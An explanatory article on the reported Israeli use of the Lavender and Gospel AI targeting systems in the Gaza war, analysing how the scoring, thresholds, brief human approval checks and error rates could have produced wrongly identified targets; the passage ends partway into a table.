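# Reported seconds-long human approval of AI-generated targets in the Gaza war

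## The reports and the systems they describe

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, its Hebrew-language partner Local Call and the British newspaper The Guardian reported that Israeli officers had approved people in Gaza as bombing targets after checks lasting seconds. Officers who spoke to the outlets said the names came from Lavender, a system that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military denies using artificial intelligence to identify militants and says an analyst examines every target independently.

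The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, which governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. Militants killed around 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages. Israel responded with airstrikes on Gaza, a territory of about 2.3 million people, and then a ground invasion. The reported target lists covered the military wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

### What came out, and when

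Yuval Abraham, a journalist and filmmaker based in Jerusalem, wrote both of the central articles. The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared on 30 November 2023 and was based on conversations with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It described the Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora), a system that recommends buildings and other structures for attack. The second, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), appeared on 3 April 2024 and presented the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian. Meyer (2024) summarised them the next day in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, written for the business magazine Fortune, and noted that Fortune could not verify them.

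Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), published that September, is only partly based on the press reports. It also draws on public statements by Israeli officials, interviews with experts and material the military put online. The organisation confirmed that the military was using a tool that alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home, as "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does. It could not document when and where the military used any of these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

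In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered a documentary, *NAZA*, at the Venice film festival. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, and officers use it as a unit, so "20 NAZA" means twenty civilians expected to die in a strike. The two directors explain in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and that they had already published some of the testimony in their earlier investigations. Much of the film's reporting was therefore not new, as Los Angeles Times' *Troubling documentary 'NAZA' details Israel's AI-assisted airstrikes in Gaza* (2026) also observed. The film's 24 interviewees can't be added to the earlier six and seven to make 37 witnesses, because some of them may be the same people. They also discuss a variety of subjects, of which AI targeting is only one.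 The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* raises this objection as part of a wider criticism of the film's sourcing.

### How a person became a target in earlier wars

The Israeli military uses "incrimination" to mean establishing that a person belongs to an armed group and that the military may attack him. The sources told Abraham that in previous wars this was slow and was done one person at a time. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find his address and contact details, and finally know in real time when he was at home.

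The military called a man who came through this procedure a "human target", a term it reserved for senior operatives. The rules of its International Law Department allowed it to kill such a person in his home even with civilians around him. The sources said officers marked these people very carefully because killing them this way often meant killing their families too. The list had a few dozen names.

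A security official who had taken part in earlier operations told +972 Magazine that intelligence did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing in those operations. He said his superiors would not always approve a strike even if it was expected to kill no more than five civilians, but they did approve it if they knew that a senior commander lived in the home.

Even attacks on senior figures were contentious, as two cases from the early 2000s show. In 2002 the air force bombed the home of Salah Shehade, then head of Hamas's military wing. The bomb killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children, and caused an uproar in Israel and abroad. The following year several Hamas leaders met in a residential building in Gaza. With the Shehade case in mind, the military dropped a quarter-ton bomb, although a one-ton bomb would have been more likely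 to kill them, and the leaders escaped.

The November 2023 article also reports that Israel bombed family homes on a large scale in the 2014 war, which complicates the picture of earlier restraint. Of the Palestinians killed in that war, 606, about a quarter of the civilian dead, belonged to families whose homes Israel had hit. A 2015 United Nations report called this "a new pattern". The change that the sources describe is that the military now pursued low-ranking people in their homes, and in large numbers.

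### Every member a target

After 7 October 2023, according to the sources, the military decided to treat every operative of Hamas's military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. Israel put the number of Hamas members in Gaza at roughly 30,000. The decision expanded the pool of human targets from dozens to tens of thousands, most of them unknown to Israeli intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives (suspected low-ranking members of the two military wings) and did not know who they were.

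The old procedure was too slow to cover 30,000 people. No source reports how long an incrimination file took to prepare, but suppose, for illustration, that each took one officer one working day. A team of 100 officers would then need 300 working days, and some of the addresses would be out of date long before they finished.

The air force was also using up targets quickly. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that, attacking 100 to 200 targets a day, it had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In the first 35 days of the new war, it attacked 15,000 targets by the military's count, or about 430 a day. Bombing at that rate depended on people or machines producing new targets just as fast.

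The sources said the mass bombing of junior operatives took place early in the war. By April 2024, they said, the military no longer generated such targets in bulk, partly because of American pressure. It had also become harder to link people to houses, because most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and nearly the whole population had fled.

### The human bottleneck

Before the war, a senior Israeli intelligence officer had argued for automating this work in *The Human-Machine Team*, published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Human Rights Watch names the author as Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch. Abraham quotes Sariel describing a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them. Sariel argues that however many people an army assigns, they cannot process enough information in wartime to produce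 enough targets each day. He proposes a "target machine" that learns from phone data, social media connections, photographs and battlefield information. He writes that it could produce tens of thousands of targets, while humans would still decide whether to attack them.

That last condition is hard to reconcile with the rest. Sariel's bottleneck includes both search and approval, but the machine he describes speeds up only the search. If people keep the decision, someone must decide on every additional name, so the army must either find more people to decide or have them decide faster. The officers who spoke to Abraham describe faster decisions.

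The most often quoted figures for how fast the military finds targets come from Aviv Kochavi, who gave them to the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023, shortly after he stepped down as the military's chief of staff. He was describing how the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers that the military set up in 2019, worked during Operation Guardian of the Walls, an 11-day campaign in Gaza in May 2021. He said the military had at times produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year, but "the machine" had now produced 100 in a single day. The Jewish Press (2024) quotes him as adding that the military attacked half of them.

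That is a 730-fold increase when annualised, which is hard to take as a measure of ordinary output because Kochavi compared a lean year with a day in the middle of a campaign. According to JNS's *IDF identifies as many targets in a month*, he gave a far smaller ratio at a military intelligence conference, where he said that a year's worth of targets now took a month or two, depending on the front. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* gives ten targets per ten days of work before 2019 and around 100 afterwards. The three comparisons may not cover the same fronts, and a roughly tenfold gain looks like the safer estimate for routine work. All three count targets the military produced, not strikes, and none measures how long an officer looked at a name in October 2023.

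### Buildings, people and the decision to attack

OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites posts on the military's website saying that Unit 8200 developed the Gospel. The system won an innovation award in 2020. The military has never hidden the system, and said in a statement of 2 November 2023 that the Gospel allowed it to use automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The system uses surveillance data to recommend structures to bomb, including tunnels, high-rise buildings and the private homes of suspected operatives.

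For Abraham, the basic difference between the two systems is that the Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people. An officer would therefore have to check whether militants use the building in the first case, and who the person is in the second. In practice the two can lead to the same kind of target, since the Gospel may recommend a house because an operative lives there, and the air force may bomb a house because Lavender marked its occupant. Concern about hasty review predates the Lavender article. In 2023 a former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a human eye would go over the Gospel's targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". According to the military's own description, which it published in June 2024 and which GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises, analysts investigate each of the Gospel's suggestions independently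 and then seek an authorised officer's approval.

By either account, the Gospel is a recommendation system, software that proposes targets to people who decide whether to act. The policy literature calls such software an AI decision-support system, and Lavender, as the six officers describe it, is also one. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that a soldier launches over an area and that then picks out vehicles and strikes them. Lavender carries no weapon; an officer approves the name, and the air force drops the bomb.

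The debate over autonomous weapon systems is about whether a human takes part in the individual attack, but a recommendation system includes a human by design, so the debate is about what that person does. The officers told Abraham that they essentially treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". If that is accurate, Lavender was still a recommendation system, but the people who received its recommendations had largely stopped weighing them.

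### The reported steps

For a junior operative in the first weeks of the war, the process that the sources describe ran roughly as follows.

1. **Score.** Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and people above a threshold that officers set become potential targets.
2. **Human check.** An officer confirms that the marked person is a man, which by one officer's account took about 20 seconds.
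3. **Location.** Where's Daddy? or a similar program follows the person and alerts an officer when he enters the family home.
4. **Collateral damage estimate.** Software estimates how many civilians are in the house, and officers compare the figure with the number of deaths that the rules then permit.
5. **Strike.** The air force bombs the house, sometimes hours after the alert.

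## How Lavender rated people and produced names

The Israeli military has published no technical description of Lavender and has not let outsiders examine its targeting systems. Sylvia (2025) writes in the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean that nobody can therefore determine with any precision how these systems work. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no reply when it published its findings that September.

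The evidence consists of what officers told Abraham, a lecture that an intelligence commander gave eight months before the war, and reconstructions by outsiders who drew largely on those two sources. All of them describe the same basic process, in which Lavender takes surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents, identifies characteristics that known militants share, and rates each person based on those characteristics. The military calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

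### The 2023 lecture

In February 2023 the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, named in reports only as "Col. Yoav", spoke at Tel Aviv University's AI week. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said one of the centre's most significant tools locates "dangerous people" from a list of people the military has already incriminated. Human Rights Watch adds that he presented it as a tool "for finding new terrorists" and said it was first used in Gaza in 2021.

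The Jerusalem Post quotes his summary of the method, the closest thing to a public specification from the military. The unit starts with "original subgroups" of people, identifies their close circle of personal connections, calculates relevant features, ranks the results and sets thresholds. It uses feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm. The lecture slides Abraham obtained show much the same sequence. The machine receives data on existing Hamas operatives, learns their features, and rates other Palestinians by how similar they are to those operatives.

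"We rank the results and determine the threshold," Yoav said. He added that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions" and that the military puts a lot of ethical emphasis on this. He said the tools were there to help intelligence officers "break their barriers". The officers who used Lavender in the war agree that people set the threshold, but they dispute how much anyone decided after that.

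He also said that in the May 2021 campaign the system identified commanders of Hamas missile squads, and that the new digital methods helped to produce 200 new targets. Reports of his talk differ on how much time the system saved. Israel Defense reports him as saying that it does in seconds what once took hundreds of investigators weeks. Ynetnews, the English edition of Ynet, gives the earlier time as hundreds of hours, and The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that the work sometimes took almost a year. Because all three accounts come from the same talk, they are decent evidence that the tool was fast but poor evidence of how much time it saved.

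More importantly for judging Lavender, the 2021 tool reportedly searched a group far smaller than the population of Gaza, with a far higher share of militants. Ynetnews writes that it picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants", and the method quoted in The Jerusalem Post begins with the close circle of people already of interest. Lavender reportedly had to find mostly unknown junior operatives among 2.3 million people. If Israel's estimate of roughly 30,000 Hamas members is right, about one resident in 77 belonged to the organisation. The 2021 tool's success is therefore weak evidence that Lavender succeeded at this harder task.

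It's also unclear whether Yoav meant Lavender. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool that uses the same underlying technology. Abraham writes that the military developed Lavender to create human targets in the current war, which would make the 2021 system a forerunner.

### The data and the features

In machine learning, a feature is a recorded characteristic that software can compare across people, such as how often someone changes phone number. The sources told Abraham that Lavender learned the features of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives and then looked for the same features in the general population. A person with several incriminating features got a high rating.

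Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, analysed the system in a June 2026 paper, *Automating civilian harm*. That September they discussed it with the German news site Netzpolitik in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Rehak lists the kinds of data that Israel holds on Gaza:

- satellite and drone imagery, and video surveillance footage
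- phone locations, the content of communications, and metadata (who contacted whom, and when)
- payments and movements
- information on buildings, family relations and social structures

He says that Lavender combines all of this, but his list comes from investigative journalism, so it does not independently confirm what went into the software. The interview's introduction is even less reliable, because it says Lavender detects vehicles and other objects in real time, whereas the officers describe a system that rates people.

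According to Human Rights Watch, Gaza's telecommunications ministry counted 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before October 2023, fewer than one for every two residents. Young children account for part of the gap, but a system that rates almost everyone must still rate many people who have no phone of their own, using a relative's phone or other records.

The best-known examples of features come from Yossi Sariel's 2021 book, and no source has confirmed that Lavender used them. Sariel suggests that a person's rating could rise if he is in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changes his phone every few months or often changes his address. He writes of "hundreds and thousands" of such features. People would choose the first ones, and the machine would find others over time. Human Rights Watch repeats some of his examples but says only that the book "may provide some insight", because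 it is impossible to know fully what raises a score without access to Lavender.

Officers said Lavender sometimes flagged people whose communication patterns resembled an operative's, people who had the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a device that an operative had once owned. These errors imply that the system, or whatever supplied its data, used communications records, names and some register linking devices to people.

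If Lavender did use changes of phone and address, and had learned from peacetime data, it would have given higher ratings to large numbers of displaced people unless engineers retrained it or dropped those features. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. One source told Abraham that in war Palestinians "change phones all the time", losing them or giving them to a friend or a wife. Behaviour that might have been unusual for a civilian in September was ordinary by the end of October. Engineers were capable of adjusting the software quickly, since Yoav said his unit updated its systems 150 times in ten days in 2021. Whether they did so in 2023 is not on record.

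### Learning from known members and everyone else

Human Rights Watch concluded from the lecture that the tool relied on "positive unlabeled learning", and Rehak uses the same term for Lavender's method. Neither had a published specification to work from. The method can be compared with the more familiar supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have sorted into two kinds. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that users have marked as spam or as ordinary mail.

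Israeli intelligence had a list of people it believed to be militants. To build a matching list of confirmed civilians, someone would have had to clear people one at a time. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids that work. It needs a set of known members (the positives) and a much larger set of people nobody has classified (the unlabelled). Most of the unlabelled are civilians, but some are militants intelligence has not yet identified, whom the software is supposed to find. Human Rights Watch describes the unlabelled data as "negative", which is slightly imprecise, because software that treated everyone in that group as a confirmed civilian would learn to give those unidentified militants low scores.

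The software works out which features are more common among the positives than among everyone else, and gives each person a score according to how strongly he shows them. Write s(x) for the score of person x and t for the threshold. The rule for producing the list is then:

**mark person x if s(x) ≥ t**

If the threshold is 80, a man who scores 79 is left off the list. Men who score 83 and 99 are both put on it, although the evidence against the man who scores 99 may be much stronger.

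Sources describe the rating differently. The officers call it the likelihood that someone is a militant, while Rehak calls it a statistical "likeness" to known cases, converted to a scale of 1 to 100. If the rating were a true likelihood, 83 of every 100 people with a score of 83 would be militants. A likeness score doesn't show what share are militants until someone checks a good number of people with that score. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a model can easily output a certainty figure for each target. It argues that analysts and commanders must still understand how the model arrived at that figure, and that other intelligence should corroborate the identification unless the certainty is close to 100 per cent.

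Because militants are a small minority, even a low rate of error among civilians produces many wrong names. Even if the software found all of the 30,000 members Israel estimates, wrongly marking 1 per cent of the other 2.27 million residents would add 22,700 people, making 43 per cent of the list wrong. To reach the 90 per cent accuracy that the sources say officers found in a hand-checked sample, it could wrongly mark only about one non-member in 680. That standard is achievable but demanding with data as messy as wartime phone records.

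The method has two further weaknesses. First, the training data cannot show how often the software is wrong about civilians, because nobody has confirmed who the civilians are. To find out, the military has to investigate a sample of names separately. Second, the method depends on the known members resembling the unknown ones. Israel had reportedly not tracked junior operatives before the war, so the training list may have contained too many commanders and too few ordinary fighters. The software would then have looked for people who communicate as commanders do, but a junior operative's phone record may well be closer to his neighbour's than to a commander's. No source gives the make-up of the list, so this is a risk of the method, not a documented fault of Lavender.

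Sources disagree on what to call Lavender's training method. An analysis published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, calls it supervised learning, which means training on labelled data. The officers' descriptions fit either that term or positive-unlabelled learning. The difference matters in practice because, with a reliable set of labelled civilians, the military could have estimated the rate of false alarms from its own data. Positive-unlabelled learning is the better-supported account because it comes from a presentation by the officer in charge, though the presentation may have been about a related tool.

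Human Rights Watch says that applying the technique to a large population involves a good deal of "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is a fair description of the individual case, since a high score does not confirm anything about the man who has it. But it understates the technique's usefulness across a group, where a ranking of this kind can be far better than chance and might save an analyst a great deal of time in deciding which files to open first. The ranking becomes a problem when people rely on it instead of reading the file.

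### Who counted as an operative

Lavender learned what to look for from data on people whom the military had labelled "Hamas operatives". One source, who worked with the military data science team that trained it, told Abraham that the team used the term loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he does not consider militants, and workers in civil defence, Gaza's fire and rescue service.

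A hypothetical rescue worker might call the police, hospitals and his colleagues at all hours, and travel to places that have just been attacked. If the training data labels enough men like him as "operatives", the software learns to treat night-time calls and trips to bombed streets as signs of being an operative. It then raises the scores of other people with the same habits, including ambulance drivers, journalists and volunteers who were never labelled. The source argued that even someone who thinks civil defence workers are legitimate targets should worry about training on their communication profiles, because it makes the system more likely to pick out other civilians by mistake.

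This is one man's account, but it fits what the senior officer B. said separately about the machine's output. B. said the military at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He said these people helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers, and he did not think they were worth the bombs.

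Checking more names would not necessarily expose the problem, because officers who also count a rescue worker as Hamas would record him as a correct result when they check a sample. Another source doubted that there was a clear line between operatives and other people. He asked whether someone counts as an operative if he helps Hamas in various ways but takes no salary from it, or if he used to belong to it but has left.

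Human Rights Watch is also concerned about the broad legal definitions Israel applies in the occupied territories. In the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people for membership alone. Human Rights Watch says that if Lavender's training relied on similarly broad definitions, its output would reflect them. Nobody has shown which legal definitions the data science team used. Lavender also marked some minors, according to one of Abraham's sources, who said that operatives are normally over 17 "but that was not a condition".

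In the abstract of a conference talk, Rehak (2026) goes much further and argues that the actual goal of such systems is to harm civilians. The account of the training data does not establish that goal, because haste, indifference or a sincere belief that every Hamas employee is a fair target would have produced the same labels.

### The threshold and the list of 37,000

RUSI infers that the military probably had a threshold for deciding whether a strike was warranted, but no source reports it as a number. "In a day without targets", B. told Abraham, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He said that officers were under constant pressure, that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets, and that they got through the existing ones very quickly.

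According to this account, the demand for targets helped set the standard of evidence. A man rated 75 might have become a potential target from one day to the next, although nobody had learned anything new about him.

How lowering the threshold affects the quality of the list depends on who scores just below the old one. In an invented example, a town has 10,000 residents, of whom 100 are militants, and the software scores them fairly well. Of the 50 people who score 90 or more, 45 are militants, as are 30 of the 60 people in the 80s and 15 of the 200 people in the 70s. The remaining ten militants score below 70, along with nearly everyone else. Precision is the share of marked people who are militants.

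| Threshold | People marked | Militants | Wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 80 | 110 | 75 | 35 | 68% |
| 70 | 310 | 90 | 220 | 29% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 30 militants and 30 people who are not militants. Lowering it again to 70 adds only 15 more militants and 185 others. The software has not changed, but most people who closely resemble known militants are already on the list, so each further step down the ranking adds more civilians. The exact figures depend on the example, but precision falls as the threshold drops whenever people with higher scores are more likely to be militants, which is what the scores are meant to show.

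Sylvia also concludes that, if the system itself is good, a high threshold reduces the risk that civilians die through misidentification, while a low one could result in an effectively indiscriminate campaign. Lavender therefore has no single accuracy figure, because its accuracy depends on the threshold set by policy.

B. said the numbers depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", which combines two separate settings, the rating threshold and the definition of an operative. Lowering the threshold adds weaker matches to the list without changing anyone's rating. Broadening the definition changes the ratings themselves if the broader definition is used in the training data, and a rescue worker may move from the middle of the ranking to the top. Raising the threshold again would then remove the weaker matches but leave the rescue worker on the list.

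The largest reported list marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior, according to four of Abraham's six sources. The military denied that such a kill list existed. B. called the figure a peak and said that the numbers changed all the time. It is best read as the size of the list when the settings were at their most permissive, and it does not count strikes or deaths.

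That is about one resident in 62, and some 7,000 more people than Israel's rough estimate of Hamas's membership. Lavender was also looking for members of Islamic Jihad, so the extra 7,000 were not necessarily errors. But the list can't have been both complete and confined to Hamas, and B.'s remarks suggest that some of the extra names belonged to police officers and civil defence workers. None of the sources reports which threshold applied when officers checked a sample and found it 90 per cent accurate. If it was higher than on the days when targets ran short, the lists from those days contained a larger share of wrong names than the sample did.

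## What officers checked in seconds, and which errors that could catch

After Lavender listed someone, an officer still had to approve the person as a target. The fullest account of this step comes from B., the senior officer who described the constant pressure for more targets. He told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens every day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

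B. spent the 20 seconds checking that the target was a man. The military assumed that the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women, so a woman on the list meant that the machine had probably made a mistake. He said it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's, which suggests that officers listened to calls from the phone linked to the name. If the voice was male, there was permission to bomb the target, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

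Because of that condition, the 20-second check did not lead directly to a strike. It approved a person as a target, and later steps could still delay or stop the attack. But after the male/female check, nobody was required to ask again whether someone marked as a junior operative was a militant.

### What officers did not have to check

According to the sources, no rule required officers to find out why Lavender had given someone a high rating, or to look at the raw intelligence behind it. They said the military in effect asked them to treat the machine's result as an order. An officer who wanted to examine the intelligence could presumably still do so.

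The minimum check applied to junior operatives, who made up most of the list. One source said verifying the information was worth an intelligence officer's time only when the target was a senior Hamas commander. The 20-second figure therefore does not describe how the military approved a battalion commander as a target.

Verification also seems to have varied between units, according to officers cited in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, an investigation for The New York Times (Kingsley, 2024). In some units, a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm a man as a militant. Other officers would confirm him only if they overheard him talking about his involvement in Hamas's military wing. That is a far higher standard, since a man may make dozens of calls without mentioning it. B.'s 20 seconds is best read as the practice of some officers at one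 stage of the war, and nobody has published an average.

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that its directives require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of the targets they identify, and that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. By that account, an officer who approved a man after hearing his voice was violating those directives, but the officers who spoke to Abraham say this check was the rule.

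An officer could also do the male/female check correctly and still miss a bad translation, because recognising a man's voice takes no knowledge of Arabic. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that a person's profile shows the time of an intercepted call and the names and numbers of the people on it. Listening to the original audio or reading a translated transcript takes an extra step. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations.

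### How the check shrank

Officers checked more at the start of the war. "At first, we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused," B. said. Lavender was then only an auxiliary tool, which is how the military still describes its information systems.

Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. Based on that result, the military approved the automatic adoption of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Officers then stopped looking for mistakes in each case and, B. said, checked only that the target was a man.

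Manufacturers use samples in a similar way. If a factory tests 300 parts from a large batch and finds 30 faulty, it learns that roughly a tenth of the batch is faulty, but not which of the untested parts are. It may ship the batch anyway if customers can return the bad ones. One source who had used Lavender described much the same reasoning: "Mistakes were treated statistically." By that reasoning, an officer didn't need to know that Lavender had identified a particular man correctly, because it was correct often enough overall. But unlike the sale of a faulty part, a strike on a wrongly identified man can't be reversed.

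The dates in the testimony don't quite match. Automatic use of the lists began two weeks into the war, around 21 October 2023. An officer, E., told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which would mean that it was ending just as automatic use began. Another source said that officers put tens of thousands of people into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The two men may have worked in different places, or one may have misremembered.

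This makes it impossible to say how many names officers approved after the 20-second check. The largest reported list had 37,000 people on it, but no source says officers checked them all. B. also said officers "didn't go through them one by one" when describing the houses that the air force bombed at five in the morning. Taken literally, this means officers didn't check each person even briefly, but he may have meant that nobody examined each case seriously.

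### The officers' defence

Some officers defended the arrangement. "It has proven itself," B. said of Lavender. He trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he said everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October. He said that "the machine did it coldly" and that this made it easier.

A grieving soldier might see a militant in every file, while software at least applies the same formula to everyone. That is a reasonable argument about who should pick the targets, but a much weaker one for dropping the review, because a reviewer at this stage could only take names off the list. Even a reviewer bent on revenge could do no worse than approve every name, which is close to what the officers say they did.

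Another intelligence source said in his defence, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." He did not want to spend manpower on a junior militant, and he was willing to live with the mistaken attacks and civilian deaths that would result from using artificial intelligence.

His argument deserves more weight, because careful checking does take people away from other work, and a militant left alone may go on to kill someone. But one of Abraham's sources called low-ranking men "garbage targets", and if a man matters so little that he isn't worth an hour of an analyst's time, the military also loses little by waiting until it is sure who he is.

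### How long a longer check would have taken

Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or a little over two hours for a hundred analysts working at once. At one hour per name, it would take 37,000 hours. The same hundred analysts, working ten hours a day, would need 37 days, so if they had started on 7 October they would have finished in the middle of November.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | With 100 analysts working ten hours a day |
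|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | About 6 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 37 days |
| 10 hours | 370,000 hours | 370 days |

The hour is an assumption, since no source says how long a proper check of a junior operative would take. Officers told Kingsley that tracing the phones of a building's other known residents could alone take more than an hour, but they did this after settling on the target, to check who else was in danger. The old procedure for senior operatives may well have been closer to the last row of the table.

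The Conversation cites a 2023 report by the news site Middle East Eye in which an Israeli intelligence office called human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza "not feasible at all". That is believable if each name takes ten hours to review, but at one hour each, a hundred analysts could review 1,000 people a day, more than twice the roughly 430 targets of all kinds that the air force attacked daily in the first 35 days of the war. Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were searching for targets, though many had other tasks.

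The comparison is somewhat unfair to the military, because it needed more approved names than it had strikes. The tracking systems followed many people until some of them came home, so a longer list produced more opportunities to strike. Still, officers could have kept the longer review for people whom the systems had just located. According to the sources, several hours sometimes passed between the alert and the bombing, which would have left time for such a review. This would probably have taken much less staff time than reviewing every name on the list before tracking began.

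B. said he handled "dozens" of names a day. If that means 50, checking them at 20 seconds each took about 17 minutes. Ten minutes each would have taken eight hours and 20 minutes, so the number of names did not by itself force him to stop at 20 seconds. He did not say what other work he had, so the figure doesn't show that he had time for longer checks. It also doesn't show whether anyone else looked at the names before or after him.

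Officers seem to have used the time they saved to find more targets. Several told Kingsley that the military encouraged them to propose a certain number of targets each day, and that the air force had gone through much of its pre-war list within days. RUSI judged that the military's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy, and the calculations above are consistent with that.

### How many names would be wrong

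The 90 per cent result measures precision. It does not show how many militants Lavender missed, because the staff sampled only people it had selected.

If the figure held for the whole list, 33,300 of the 37,000 people on it would be members of an armed group and 3,700 would not. Those 3,700 would be about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's non-members, but officers reviewed only people on the list, and one in ten of those would be wrongly listed.

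The accuracy estimate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of "several hundred" names, which could mean 300. If 270 of 300 were right, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual allowance for chance in sampling, would run from about 86 to 93 per cent. On a list of 37,000, that means roughly 2,600 to 5,200 wrong names. A sample of 800 would narrow the interval to about 88 to 92 per cent. These ranges assume that the people who checked the sample by hand made no mistakes.

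### What a man's voice could reveal

The male/female check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman, or that a man's wife was now using his phone. It could not distinguish a militant from any other man, so officers could not use it to find the men among the several thousand people wrongly marked.

B. described a mistake that the check could not catch. An operative gives his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The high rating came from the operative's calls and contacts, but somebody else now answers the phone. The officer hears a man's voice and approves the target, and the tracking system follows the phone to the new owner's home. "That person will be bombed in his house with his family," B. said. He added that this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

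Human Rights Watch, without relying on B., similarly argued that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, especially in a conflict zone, where people may have to change devices or numbers in an emergency. To notice that someone else had the phone, an officer would need to know whose voice he was hearing. He could compare it with an older recording of the operative, or wait for the speaker to give his name. The units that waited for a man to talk about his own role in the military wing had a fair chance of catching this error.

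The sources describe other kinds of error, and the check would miss most of them too. The remedies in the last column below are suggestions.

| Error | Would the speaker's sex reveal it? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marks a woman, or a woman is using a marked man's phone | Usually | The male/female check |
| The operative has given his phone to another man | No | An earlier recording of the operative's voice |
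| A man has the same name and nickname as an operative | No | His identity number, address or family |
| A policeman or rescue worker has calling habits like an operative's | No | Finding out what his job is |
| Software has mistranslated a call | No | An Arabic speaker who listens to the original |
| The database has an old address or phone number | Only if a woman now has the phone | Recent evidence from another source |

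Six officers told Kingsley that the military's databases sometimes contained outdated information, which made officers more likely to mistake a civilian for a combatant.

Errors can also come from outside the rating. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the mistake behind a strike that went wrong could have happened at any point, for example because earlier faulty information had flagged the wrong home. The agency also reported that an officer caught an error after a targeting system identified a list of high school students as potential fighters. The only incriminating evidence in their files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which turned out to be an exam list with at least 1,000 names. The officer said those people might have been wrongly flagged if he hadn't noticed.

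The reports don't say whether the system was Lavender, but the case shows what a review can catch. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet and understood the title could have noticed the problem. An officer who only listened for male voices would have approved every boy on the list whose voice had broken. He might have approved younger boys too, since one of Abraham's sources said that targets did not have to be over 17.

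### Comparing two kinds of review

The effect of a review depends on two numbers. Let p be the precision of the list before the review, c the share of wrong names that the reviewers catch, and r the share of real members whom they reject by mistake. Then:

**precision after review = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]**

The numerator is the number of real members left on the list, and the denominator is the total number of people left on it. If c and r are equal, as when a reviewer crosses out names at random, the list gets shorter but its precision doesn't change.

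If one wrong name in ten is a woman's, and the officers recognise all of these women without rejecting any real member, the male/female check removes 370 people. Precision rises from 90 to 90.9 per cent, and 3,330 wrong names stay on the list. On these assumptions, B.'s "zero added value" is a slight exaggeration.

If analysts read the file in a longer review, caught half of all the errors and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the real members, they would remove 1,850 wrong names and bring precision to 94.5 per cent.

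| Review | Names left | Real members left | Wrong names left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
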